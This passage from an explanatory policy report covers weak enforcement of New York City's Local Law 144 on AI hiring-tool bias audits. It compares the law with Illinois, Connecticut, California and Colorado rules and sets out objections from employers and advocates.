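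Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these cases concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The cases are potential breaches, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the problems arose among employers that had at least tried to comply, and the comparison does not cover employers that published no audit.

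The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of these calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying, especially as applicants often don't know that software has screened them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will improve how it handles complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it resisted recommendations to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, and to investigate all the potential breaches. (Timko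 and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

In August 2026, the lawyers writing for the Washington Legal Foundation still said that enforcement could tighten if the department carried out the recommendations. The law has also lost some federal support. Its designers expected employers with poor published ratios to risk an EEOC investigation, but the EEOC has since stopped pursuing disparate impact cases.

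### What other states require

Newer state laws rely less on audits.

| Law | Requires an audit | Position on discriminatory effects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | Requires disclosure only | In force since July 2023 |
| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | No | Bans AI use that has a discriminatory effect | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 | No | Using a tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | Starts October 2027 |

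Illinois also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics, and requires them to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions. The state drafted detailed rules for these notices but had postponed them as of June 2026. Connecticut will require employers to disclose a tool's purpose, its trade name and the data it analyses. Earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers explain the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but legislators removed that requirement.

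Connecticut's courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias. California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025, also make such testing relevant to a discrimination claim but do not require an audit. Colorado passed a law in 2024 with broader duties to assess AI systems for discrimination, then postponed its effective date in 2025.

Illinois makes employers liable for what their tools do, which gives them a reason to test, but they do not have to publish anything. New York City requires employers to publish ratios but does not act on the results. A law that combined liability with a public audit would be stronger than either law, though it would give employers even more reason to claim that their tools were not covered.

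### Employers' and advocates' objections

Employers object that the New York law is vague and penalises those who follow it. An employer that accepts it is covered must pay for an annual audit and publish figures that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use. A competitor that decides it is exempt avoids both, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case could cost much more. A lawyer could therefore reasonably conclude that publishing is riskier than not publishing.

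Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the software even though the city was not enforcing the law. That may protect applicants from a biased tool. But the law does not require audits of human recruiters, so applicants will not know whether recruiters are any fairer than the software they replace.

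Advocates consider the law too weak. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, says the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, note that industry lobbying helped to shape the law's narrow definition of the tools it covers. They want employers to register a tool and its audit with the city before using the tool. They also want the city to publish all audits in one place and keep the old ones, and auditors to test the thresholds employers actually use.

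Employers struggle to tell whether the definition covers them, and advocates cannot prove that it does. A simpler rule could cover any software that scores, ranks or filters applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. More employers would then have to pay for audits, including some whose recruiters barely look at the score. The city could limit the cost by letting vendors supply one technical audit for all their clients, so that each employer would add only its own selection rates by job. Employers already hold most of the records needed, but they would still have to handle missing data for the many applicants who do not state their race or sex.
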